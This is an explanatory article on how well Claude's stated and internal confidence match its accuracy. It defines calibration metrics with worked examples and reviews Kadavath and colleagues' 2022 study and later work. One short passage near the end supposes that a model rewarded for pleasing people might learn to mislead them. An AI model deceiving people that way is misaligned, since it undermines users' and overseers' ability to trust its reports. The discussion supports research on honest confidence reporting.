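# Calibration of Claude's internal and verbalized confidence

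## What does it mean for Claude to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Claude is a family of large language models that the company Anthropic develops and sells. Like other such models it sometimes gives wrong answers in fluent, assured prose, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little to go on except how sure the model seems. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, write the condition as

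$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The equation has to hold at every level $p$. No real system meets it exactly, so in practice the question is how far a model falls from it.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not a single answer. One wrong answer given at 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that gets 30% of a test right and gives every answer 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, while a model that is right 95% of the time but always claims certainty is miscalibrated. A further property, discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. The 30% model has no discrimination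 because it gives every answer the same confidence.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it intends for Claude (published in January 2026), says that Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even when official scientific or government bodies take another position. Claude should also acknowledge doubt or ignorance when relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

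A model can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. If its internal confidence in a falsehood is 99% and it states 99%, it has conveyed its confidence faithfully but is still badly calibrated. Testing whether a model's confidence fits the evidence means comparing that confidence with the truth, whereas a test of how faithfully the model conveys it compares one expression of confidence with another.

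### Where confidence can be read

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. These probabilities are the most direct form of internal confidence. For example, if the next token must be the letter of an answer to a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" is the model's confidence in option B.

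Confidence is harder to measure from the model's probabilities when it answers in free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study, gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The model's probability is split between these two wordings, so the probability of either one understates its confidence in the answer. The researchers therefore showed the model all the options first and had it reply with a letter. Researchers can also show the model a proposed answer and read off the probability it assigns to that answer being correct, called P(True), or train a small classifier on the model's internals to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, before it gives one.

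Researchers use agreement among repeated samples as a proxy for a model's internal confidence. If they ask the same question 20 times and 15 replies agree, they take the confidence to be 75%. With 20 samples, the standard error of that estimate is nearly 10 percentage points, and a person or another model has to decide which replies mean the same thing. Agreement also measures only consistency, and a model with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer all 20 times.

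Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is the easiest kind of confidence to collect, but the ways of asking vary. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models give a probability between 0 and 1 to every option of a multiple-choice question, and divided each by the total when they did not add up to 1. On one of their question sets, the model rated an answer that the researchers supplied instead of giving its own. Mei and colleagues asked for a figure from 0 to 100 under four prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, a request for a confidence at each step, and a request for the five best guesses with a confidence for each. A figure for "Claude's stated confidence" therefore means little without the prompt used to get it. The model also generates this number the same way it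 generates any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the model's underlying probabilities.

Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. It works as a confidence scale with two levels. A model can err by answering when it should have abstained, or by abstaining when it would have been right. A model that declines the right questions can have the same abstention rate as one that declines at random, so researchers need to know the model's accuracy on the questions it answered and estimate how it would have done on the rest.

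Most users see Claude's confidence expressed in words such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". To compute calibration error, someone must first assign these words probabilities, and readers disagree about what probability "probably" implies. Discrimination can be measured without assigning probabilities, by checking whether the claims Claude hedges are wrong more often than the claims it states flatly.

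### Base models and post-training

Internal confidence in particular depends on how a model was trained. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The usual penalty in this training is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model gets the best expected score by giving each token its true probability. If a word follows some phrase 70% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of 70%, and its expected score is worse at either 60% or 90%. This kind of training therefore pushes the model towards calibration at the level of tokens.

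Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It typically includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model towards replies that score well. The reward is for the reply as a whole and has no term for how well calibrated the probabilities behind it were. According to Mei and colleagues, RLHF damages token-level calibration because the objectives of reinforcement learning are not proper scoring rules. The Claude models that Anthropic sells have all been through post-training, but the models in the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, were almost all base models. The study's results are therefore limited evidence about the models Anthropic sells.

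### The measures, on one example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers at 95% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The model is exactly calibrated at 60% confidence but overconfident by 15 percentage points at 95%.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{conf} - \text{acc}$$

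Mean confidence here is (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.81. Accuracy is 72 out of 100, or 0.72. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, or 0.09. A negative value would mean underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, taken group by group. The researcher sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each, drops the sign, and weights by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

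$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The 95% group holds 60% of the answers and has a gap of 0.15. The 60% group has no gap, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group (0.15 here).

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

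$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Each of the 12 wrong answers at 95% confidence adds 0.9025, and together they make up more than half of the total of 20.55, which gives a score of about 0.206. Like the penalty in base-model training, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 of them, the two tie in 960, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 288. The AUROC is therefore (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only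 on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

### Why one number is not enough

If the model instead gave 72% confidence to each of the same 100 answers, its confidence would match its overall accuracy, so ECE and overconfidence would both be zero. But the number would be useless for deciding which answers to trust, so the AUROC would be 0.5. The Brier score would still improve slightly, from 0.206 to 0.202. The table compares this case with the original and two others.

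| Case | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answers at 95% (48 right), 40 at 60% (24 right) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.206 |
| Same answers, all at 72% | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 |
| Same answers, with 95% lowered to 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.192 |
| 60 answers at 95% (48 right), 40 at 60% (33 right) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.188 |

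Splitting the Brier score into parts explains the result. When every answer in a group shares the same confidence, the score equals a baseline set by overall accuracy (0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.0135 in the original case), minus a credit for discrimination (0.0096). The original model does separate its answers somewhat, but its overconfidence at 95% adds more to the score than the separation subtracts. Kadavath and colleagues use the Brier score because it combines calibration and discrimination, and because they sometimes saw one improve while the other got worse. However, a reader cannot tell from the total alone which of the two is responsible for a poor score.

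In the example, relabelling the 95% answers as 80% brings the ECE to zero without changing how the model ranks its answers. This sort of miscalibration is fairly easy to repair with a set of scored answers. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because relabelling cannot separate answers to which the model gave the same confidence.

In the bottom row of the table, the model is overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 60%, and the errors cancel, so overconfidence comes out at exactly zero. The ECE of 0.18 still shows the miscalibration. (In the original case, both measures were 0.09 only because nothing cancelled.) But ECE has no sign, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same value, which is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence next to it. The bottom row also has the lowest Brier score in the table, despite the worst calibration and below-chance discrimination,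 because the model got more questions right. Brier scores from tests with different accuracy are not comparable without the baseline, which for this model is 0.154. Kadavath and colleagues give 0.25 as chance on a two-way question, but that is the score for saying 50% every time, which is a weak standard for a model that is usually right.

Accuracy also distorts calibration figures. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer has an overconfidence of 0.01 on a test where it gets 94% right and 0.45 on a test where it gets half right, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Mei and colleagues warn that high accuracy often masks overconfidence in this way. A calibration figure for Claude from an easy test is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on a hard one.

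### How the bins change the result

ECE depends on the width of the bins, which readers seldom see. If all 100 answers from the bottom row of the table go into one wide bin, opposite errors cancel. Mean confidence and accuracy are then both 0.81, so the ECE falls from 0.18 to zero. Very narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are all close to 80% but slightly different, and each answer gets its own bin, then each bin has an accuracy of either 1 or 0 and the ECE is about 0.32. Real studies fall between these extremes, but with a few hundred questions and about ten bins, chance alone produces some gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin. These gaps add up because ECE uses their absolute values.

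Papers differ in how they bin confidence. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Mei and colleagues use bins of equal width. Michael and colleagues use ten equal-width bins and an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1, to isolate answers given with absolute certainty. Equal-width bins can leave some bins nearly empty when a model's confidence rarely falls below 80%, and the accuracy in a nearly empty bin is mostly luck. Equal-count bins avoid that problem, but they have to arbitrarily split up answers with identical confidence.

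Ties like these are normal for stated confidence. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rounded figure in 98.8% of its answers and Claude Haiku 3 in all of them. When most confidences are one of a few round numbers, the placement of bin edges matters, because answers at exactly 90% may be pooled with those in the 80s or those in the 90s, depending on the convention. LifeEval avoids part of the difficulty, since US life tables give the actual probability that each guess is close enough and the researchers do not have to estimate accuracy from right and wrong answers.

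The calibration charts and the ECE reported by Kadavath and colleagues cover somewhat different sets of predictions. A four-option question yields four probabilities. The charts, which plot confidence against the frequency of being correct, include all four. The paper computes ECE from the most likely option only, to match other work.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers outside Anthropic mostly work without access to Claude's internals. Mei and colleagues used stated confidence because developers of closed reasoning models generally do not release logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. Withholding this information is the provider's choice, since sharing it is technically possible. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returned the logarithm of each output token's probability, and the same for up to five of the most likely tokens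 at each position. A value of −0.105, for instance, corresponds to a probability of 90%.

Anthropic documents no equivalent in Claude's interface. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, for programmers who want to call Claude through OpenAI's software, lists requests for token probabilities as "ignored" and the matching response field as always empty. That page doesn't cover Anthropic's native interface, so it isn't enough to show that the native interface lacks them too. But the *Claude Platform release notes* announce no access to token probabilities in the entries from 22 September to 9 November 2026, which include the launches of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

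Researchers can still sample repeatedly, but the compatibility layer returns one reply per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests. From Claude 4.7 onwards, it also rejects any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At 1, the model samples in proportion to its own probabilities, which is the right setting for measuring agreement. However, researchers cannot use a current Claude to repeat older experiments that ran at temperature 0 to get the most probable answer. Users also cannot turn off the reasoning that Claude Opus 5.5 does before it replies. Any confidence it states therefore comes after that reasoning, and agreement among its samples reflects the answers it reached by reasoning, which may differ from those it would have given immediately.

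## Could Anthropic's early models tell whether their own answers were right?

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues published tests of four Anthropic research models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (52B). These are not the Claude models on sale today. Anthropic trained them to predict 850 billion tokens of text, about a tenth of which was code. All the results below are for base models, except for one brief experiment on RLHF versions.

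The study looked at whether a model could judge its own answers because the researchers were interested in honesty. A model can't report its confidence faithfully unless it has some way of telling what it knows. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK). To test self-judgement, they started with answers that people had written and then moved on to the model's own.

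### Multiple-choice questions with lettered options

The researchers began with every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. They added MMLU (exam questions on many academic subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), LogiQA (logic problems) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Each prompt gave the question, listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers then recorded the probability the model gave to each letter coming next.

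Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without labels and has the model write out its choice, than when the options had letters, even though the model sees all the options in both formats. The probability of a written-out option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it depends on the option's length and phrasing as well as on whether the option is right. Answering with a letter avoids this because a letter is a single token.

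With lettered answer options, the 52B model was well calibrated across BIG Bench as a whole, on TruthfulQA, and on LogiQA, which was difficult for it. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was typically good with no examples in the prompt and better with five solved ones. These came from the test itself (for BIG Bench, from the same subtask), so they showed the model what kind of question and answer to expect.

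Larger models also got more questions right, so good calibration may just be a by-product of accuracy. The BIG Bench results give some reason to doubt this, because models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they scored well. But this only compares tasks, so it doesn't rule out a link between accuracy and calibration as models grow.

### When one option is "none of the above"

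A model can choose well among options without knowing whether any of them is right. If two options are absurd and a third is merely plausible, it can put nearly all its probability on the third by elimination. The researchers replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above" to test whether models could judge each option on its own merits.

Introducing a "none of the above" option made both accuracy and calibration much worse. On MMLU, where it replaced option (D), even the 52B model gave it too little probability. If each letter is the right answer equally often, "none of the above" becomes correct for about a quarter of the questions, and a model that avoids it will get most of those wrong. Putting 5 or even 20 examples in the prompt did not fix the bias, which surprised the researchers. The change does make some questions ambiguous, such as those that ask for the best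 of several imperfect options, but Kadavath and colleagues thought it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

So the good results with lettered options partly reflect the model's ability to compare answers. They show that its probabilities are well calibrated when the right answer is among the options.

### Judging one answer as true or false

The researchers had more success when they showed the model a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. The 52B model was quite well calibrated on the BIG Bench version of this test, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar.

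Half the proposed answers in this test are right by design, so a model that said 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated. The calibration result is meaningful only because accuracy also rose with model capability. The even split doesn't hold when a model judges its own answers, because the share that are right is then its accuracy on the task. That share might be 5% or 95%, and the model has to work it out or be told.

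### P(True) on the model's own answers

To obtain P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question at temperature 1, then put that answer into a new prompt:

```
Question: [the question]
Proposed Answer: [the model's own answer]
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). The prompt doesn't identify the model as the answer's author, and a language model usually has no other evidence that it is.

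In a variant, the model sees five of its own answers before it judges one of them:

```
Question: [the question]
Here are some brainstormed ideas: [five of the model's answers]
Possible Answer: [one of the five]
Is the possible answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The possible answer is:
```

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who was the third president of the United States. Thomas Jefferson appears twice among the five ideas, James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington appear once each, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct. The list shows the model roughly how its answers vary. A researcher could count how many samples agree, but here the model can combine that agreement with any other information it has about the question.

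The study applied P(True) to five main tasks. Three require short answers: TriviaQA (trivia questions), Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage) and arithmetic (problems such as 622 × 363 − 596). The other two require long answers: GSM8k (writing out solutions to school maths problems) and HumanEval (writing Python functions).

P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples from the task. It was typically close to 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong. The prompt still included six fixed worked examples written by the researchers, three true and three false. The researchers used the first prompt they tried and did not optimise it. The 52B model's P(True) did noticeably separate right answers from wrong ones, but its confidence levels were inaccurate. For example, almost every arithmetic answer got a P(True) above 0.5, so keeping only the answers above 0.5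 would have filtered out almost nothing.

**With 20 examples from the same task,** calibration was reasonably good. The examples improved calibration much more than discrimination. One likely reason is that they show the model how often answers on the task are right. If 4 of the 20 proposed answers are true, a model whose estimates have been around 50% has good reason to lower them, even if it is no better at telling which answers are wrong. Lowering estimates in this way is close to the relabelling described earlier. The result is also limited in how far it applies to ordinary use, because someone asking a model a question rarely has 20 scored answers to similar questions.

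Showing the model five of its own answers helped significantly on all three short-answer tasks but less on GSM8k and HumanEval. Two correct worked solutions or pieces of code can differ in many ways, so seeing several is probably less useful for judging any one of them. Combining the five answers with 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

Kadavath and colleagues' most practical result for a user is that the 52B model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The paper shows the size of the improvement only in charts, without giving numbers. On GSM8k and HumanEval, the fixed prompt seemed to do better on this measure than the 20 examples, though its Brier scores were worse. The researchers suggest that the length of the answers may be responsible.

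The smaller models' Brier scores on arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval can be misleading. These models got almost every problem wrong, so they could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero, without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

The researchers also tried measuring a base model's confidence without asking it anything. The average probability of the tokens in an answer somewhat separated right answers from wrong ones. They also drew 200 answers to each question and measured their entropy, which is low when the answers are similar and high when they vary. On TriviaQA, entropy was lower for questions the model got right. On HumanEval, however, entropy predicted correctness less well as models grew, because larger models found many different correct solutions. Agreement among samples is therefore a questionable measure of confidence when a question has many right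 answers. P(True) avoids this problem because it measures confidence in one particular answer.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

A model may have more trouble recognizing its own wrong answers than wrong options on a multiple-choice test, which can be obviously wrong to it. It produces an answer only if it gives that answer a fair amount of probability. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that its own wrong answers therefore lie near the model's boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about what it has written.

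In one test, models of each size judged answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. Larger models were better judges, including of their own answers.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in base models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families, which are not Anthropic's. When one model judged answers from different models, its judgements improved the results of stronger models less than those of weaker ones, because stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

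These results are good evidence that a capable model's mistakes are subtle, but weaker evidence that a model is biased toward its own work. To show bias, a study would have to compare how a model judges its own answers with how it judges answers from a different model of equal ability. Song and colleagues report that every model's most common score for its own solutions was 10 out of 10, but the models might score other solutions just as highly.

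### Does checking improve faster than answering?

Kadavath and colleagues conclude that verification (judging an answer) improves faster than generation (producing one) as models grow. They point out that the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 exceeds overall accuracy by a wider margin in larger models.

That alone doesn't establish the claim, because the lead can widen when the model's judgement hasn't improved at all. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever its size. If a share $a$ of all its answers are right, the accuracy among the accepted ones is

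$$\frac{0.8\,a}{0.8\,a + 0.2\,(1-a)}$$

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |

Going from 5% to 30% accuracy nearly triples the gain, even if the model's judgement stays the same. The smaller models in the study were near the top of this table on arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval, so some widening was to be expected on those tasks even without better judgement.

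The experiment in which models judged each other's answers is better evidence. Larger models' errors are harder to spot, but larger models still judged their own answers better than smaller models judged theirs. Their judgement must therefore have improved by more than enough to make up for the subtler errors. It is hard to say whether judgement improved "faster" than answering, because discrimination and accuracy have no common unit.

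Song and colleagues measured the two on one scale. They had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and rate every one, then kept the highest-rated answers and checked how much accuracy rose. One rating method, which uses the probability that the model labels an answer "Correct", is almost the same as P(True). In another, the model gives a reason and then a score out of 10.

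On two sets of maths problems, the gain from the score-out-of-10 method rose steadily with the computing power used in training when measured as a share of the room left for improvement, but not when measured in percentage points. The two measures can differ because a rise from 50% to 60% is 10 points and a fifth of the available room, while a rise from 90% to 95% is 5 points but half of the room. The method that resembles P(True) was less dependable, producing no gain or a loss in some medium-sized models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

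The gain almost disappeared on trivia. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model was right 41.45% of the time. Selecting its highest-rated answers raised that by 0.28 points or lowered it by 0.05, depending on the cut-off. Song and colleagues had expected this because, in their view, a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, and checking the answer adds no new information.

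This result and the TriviaQA result can both be true of the same model because the two studies filter differently. Kadavath and colleagues drop whole questions when P(True) is low. This can improve accuracy on the remaining questions if P(True) is lower for obscure questions, even if it doesn't identify the best of the model's guesses. Song and colleagues keep every question and choose among its answers, so detecting obscure questions doesn't help. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the ability that Kadavath and colleagues measured, but the claim that checking outpaces answering rests more on the one Song and colleagues measured.

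Even when a problem is easy to check in principle, a small model may not benefit from checking its own solutions. Song and colleagues also used 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers. The 72B Qwen 2 model solved 8.82% of them and gained 17 points by selecting among its own solutions, while the 7B and smaller models gained essentially nothing.

Results for facts differ again when the candidate answer comes from someone else. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could confirm it. Models in every family could confirm facts before they could state them. The gap usually closed once a model had seen the fact often enough, so the advantage in confirming was largely limited to facts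 the model had half learned.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. On final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. Shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. The researchers supplied the altered scores, so these had not been selected for seeming plausible to the model, as its own errors are. This probably explains much of the difference from the near-zero gain on Natural Questions.

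Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness in any true/false format. When they retrained models on a changed version of a fact, the models stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Unlike the probabilities of lettered options, separate true/false judgements of rival answers don't have to add up to 100%, so a model can give equally high P(True) to two answers that contradict each other.

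The claim about verification is best supported for large models on reasoning problems, when the gain is measured relative to the room left for improvement. It is much weaker for a model's own factual answers. Neither of the later studies tested Claude.

### Truth and what people say

Kadavath and colleagues expected models with post-training to be less well calibrated, and warned that some of their methods might not work as well on these models. Their tests of generated answers covered only a few datasets, all with short answers, worked solutions or code. They hoped eventually to train models to express calibrated confidence in long conversational replies, but they did not test such replies.

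The study also did not address deception. A model rewarded in training for pleasing people might learn to mislead them, and its judgements of its own answers could then become less reliable as it became more capable. The study's upward trends with model size may not hold if this happens.

The most fundamental limit is that base models are trained to imitate human writing. When a base model judges a proposed answer, P(True) is the probability that the text continues with "(A)", which depends on what people tend to write. What people write matches the truth for a question like who was the first president of the United States, but the two differ when many people share a mistake or when a model has worked out something that people don't know. The study can't show whether P(True) tracks the truth or what people write, because people also wrote the answers that counted as correct.

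TruthfulQA helps only a little. Its questions target popular misconceptions, so good calibration on them suggests that a model can follow a careful source over a common belief. But careful sources are human too, and the result came from multiple-choice questions that included the true answer among the options.

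## Can a model be trained to predict what it knows before it answers?

A model can estimate P(IK) from the question alone, without the proposed answer that P(True) requires. With an accurate P(IK), a system could decline a question or look something up before writing anything. Base models don't produce P(IK) on their own, so Kadavath and colleagues trained them to.

### How the training works

The researchers first measured how often the model answered each question correctly. For TriviaQA, they put ten other questions with answers in the prompt to show the model the expected format, then sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. The fraction of the 30 that were correct is the target for P(IK).

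Suppose 20 of the 30 answers are right. The question then goes into the training data 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The model gives the same P(IK), $p$, to every copy, so it can't match all the labels. Its penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which adds $-\ln p$ for each "I know" and $-\ln(1-p)$ for each "I don't know":

$$L(p) = -20 \ln p - 10 \ln (1-p)$$

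The penalty is lowest where $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 2/3$. The average penalty per copy is 0.64 at that value, compared with 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.84 at $p = 0.9$. Training on yes/no labels therefore teaches the model to predict a probability. The target is an estimate, and with 30 samples its standard error is about 9 percentage points in this example. Because the labels were noisy, the researchers trained on larger batches than usual, with 7,680 examples each.

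P(IK) comes from an extra output called a value head. At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, which it normally converts into probabilities for the next token. The value head converts that list into a single probability. The researchers trained the head only at the last token of the question, and read P(IK) there too. They also updated the rest of the model during training, so P(IK) may partly reflect a predictor that training created, rather than only what was already in the original model.

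The researchers also considered having the model state its confidence. They asked it "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They hoped that putting examples in the prompt would help this version on new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they used the value head. They still thought the idea was worth returning to.

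The P(IK) training target measures how often a model's sampled answers are correct, which can differ from whether the model knows the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite integer from 1 to 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking at random. If a model has a firm misconception and gives the same wrong answer in all 30 samples, the target is zero, even though agreement among the samples would suggest complete confidence. So in principle, P(IK) training can teach a model to doubt answers that it gives consistently.

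### Ranking transfers better than calibration

On TriviaQA questions held back from training, the 52B model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The researchers then tested it on other tasks, including a new set of Python functions from GitHub. They compared a 52B classifier trained only on TriviaQA with one trained on four tasks (TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and the Python functions). Neither classifier had trained on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems.

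| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

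Both measures here use a yes/no label, so a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. This makes the Brier scores look somewhat worse than they should. A P(IK) of exactly 2/3 on the question answered correctly 20 times out of 30 still has a squared error of 0.11, because the label is 1 rather than 2/3.

Arithmetic is the clearest case of ranking that transfers without calibration. The classifier trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse. The AUROC is probably high partly because the questions range from "What is 4 plus 9?" to three-digit multiplication, so a rough sense of difficulty is enough to put most of them in order.

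P(IK) can rank questions correctly on a new task even when it is poorly calibrated. Suppose the task has three groups of questions, which the model answers correctly 90%, 60% and 20% of the time. If P(IK) is too low by the same amount in log-odds for all three, it might be 50%, 14% and 3%. Every value is far too low, but the order is unchanged, so the AUROC is too. This could happen if signs of difficulty, such as large numbers or obscure names, mean much the same on any task, but the model has to learn its overall success rate separately for each one.

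Outside the training task, P(IK) was mostly too low. On Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word, the classifier trained only on trivia gave low values to nearly every question. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning 50% to every question. (A P(IK) of 20% on every question would produce about the same score as the classifier's if the model answered 65% of them correctly.) The ranking didn't transfer well to Lambada either, with an AUROC of only 0.606.

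Training on four tasks fixed most of this, but it left only GSM8k as a test of transfer. The classifier became better at ranking GSM8k questions, with AUROC rising from 0.624 to 0.752, but its confidence was still unreliable, as P(IK) went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The GSM8k Brier scores are not very informative because the model got most of those problems wrong. Larger models also ranked questions from new tasks better than smaller ones did.

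### What happens when the prompt contains help

A model's chance of answering correctly depends on the prompt as well as on what it learned in training. The researchers had trained P(IK) without supporting material, so they tested whether adding such material to the prompt would change P(IK).

When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Adding the matching Wikipedia article also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA questions, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The researchers do not compare the change in P(IK) with the change in accuracy, so this shows that P(IK) moves in the right direction but not that it moves by the right amount.

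An experiment with hints for GSM8k problems makes it less likely that P(IK) went up only because the prompt contained more text. The good hints were worked solutions, which the researchers cut off at different points. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the solution, and it rose more consistently in the classifier trained on four tasks. Irrelevant hints, taken from other problems, lowered P(IK).

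The model had more trouble with bad hints, which were solutions the 52B model had written that led to a wrong answer. Bad hints produced lower P(IK) than good hints, but the researchers say that the models were "partially fooled". To discount a bad hint completely, the model would have to find the mistake in its own reasoning, which is the same difficulty it has when judging its own answers with P(True).

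### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model could produce all of these results without knowing anything about itself. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a classifier that had only learned to recognise those questions would still get a good AUROC. It would also respond to a helpful article, since the article makes the question easier for any model. Kadavath and colleagues recognised this problem and used a pair of 12B models to try to separate self-knowledge from general question difficulty.

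The two models had the same architecture but different training data. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through it, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA. The models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, so only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong are useful.

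| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) values to the questions that it alone got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher values to the same questions, so P(IK) contains some information specific to the model.

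It doesn't contain much, though. The gaps are 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A's average P(IK) was below 50% even on the questions that A got right and B got wrong. The comparison also covered only one pair of models and one dataset.

The result could also arise without any inner sense of knowing, because each classifier trained on its own model's record of right and wrong answers. If A happened to be better at sport and B at geography, each could learn its own strong subjects from those records, as an outside observer could. To test this, the researchers trained both models on both sets of records. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own success better than the other model does after the same training.

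B was a better starting point than A for predicting B's success, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. For predicting A's success, the two were equal at 0.863. These results could mean that B has access to its own knowledge and A doesn't, or that each model has a small advantage of about 0.013 in predicting itself and B has an equal advantage as a starting point in general. Two models aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The researchers called the results "mixed but encouraging".

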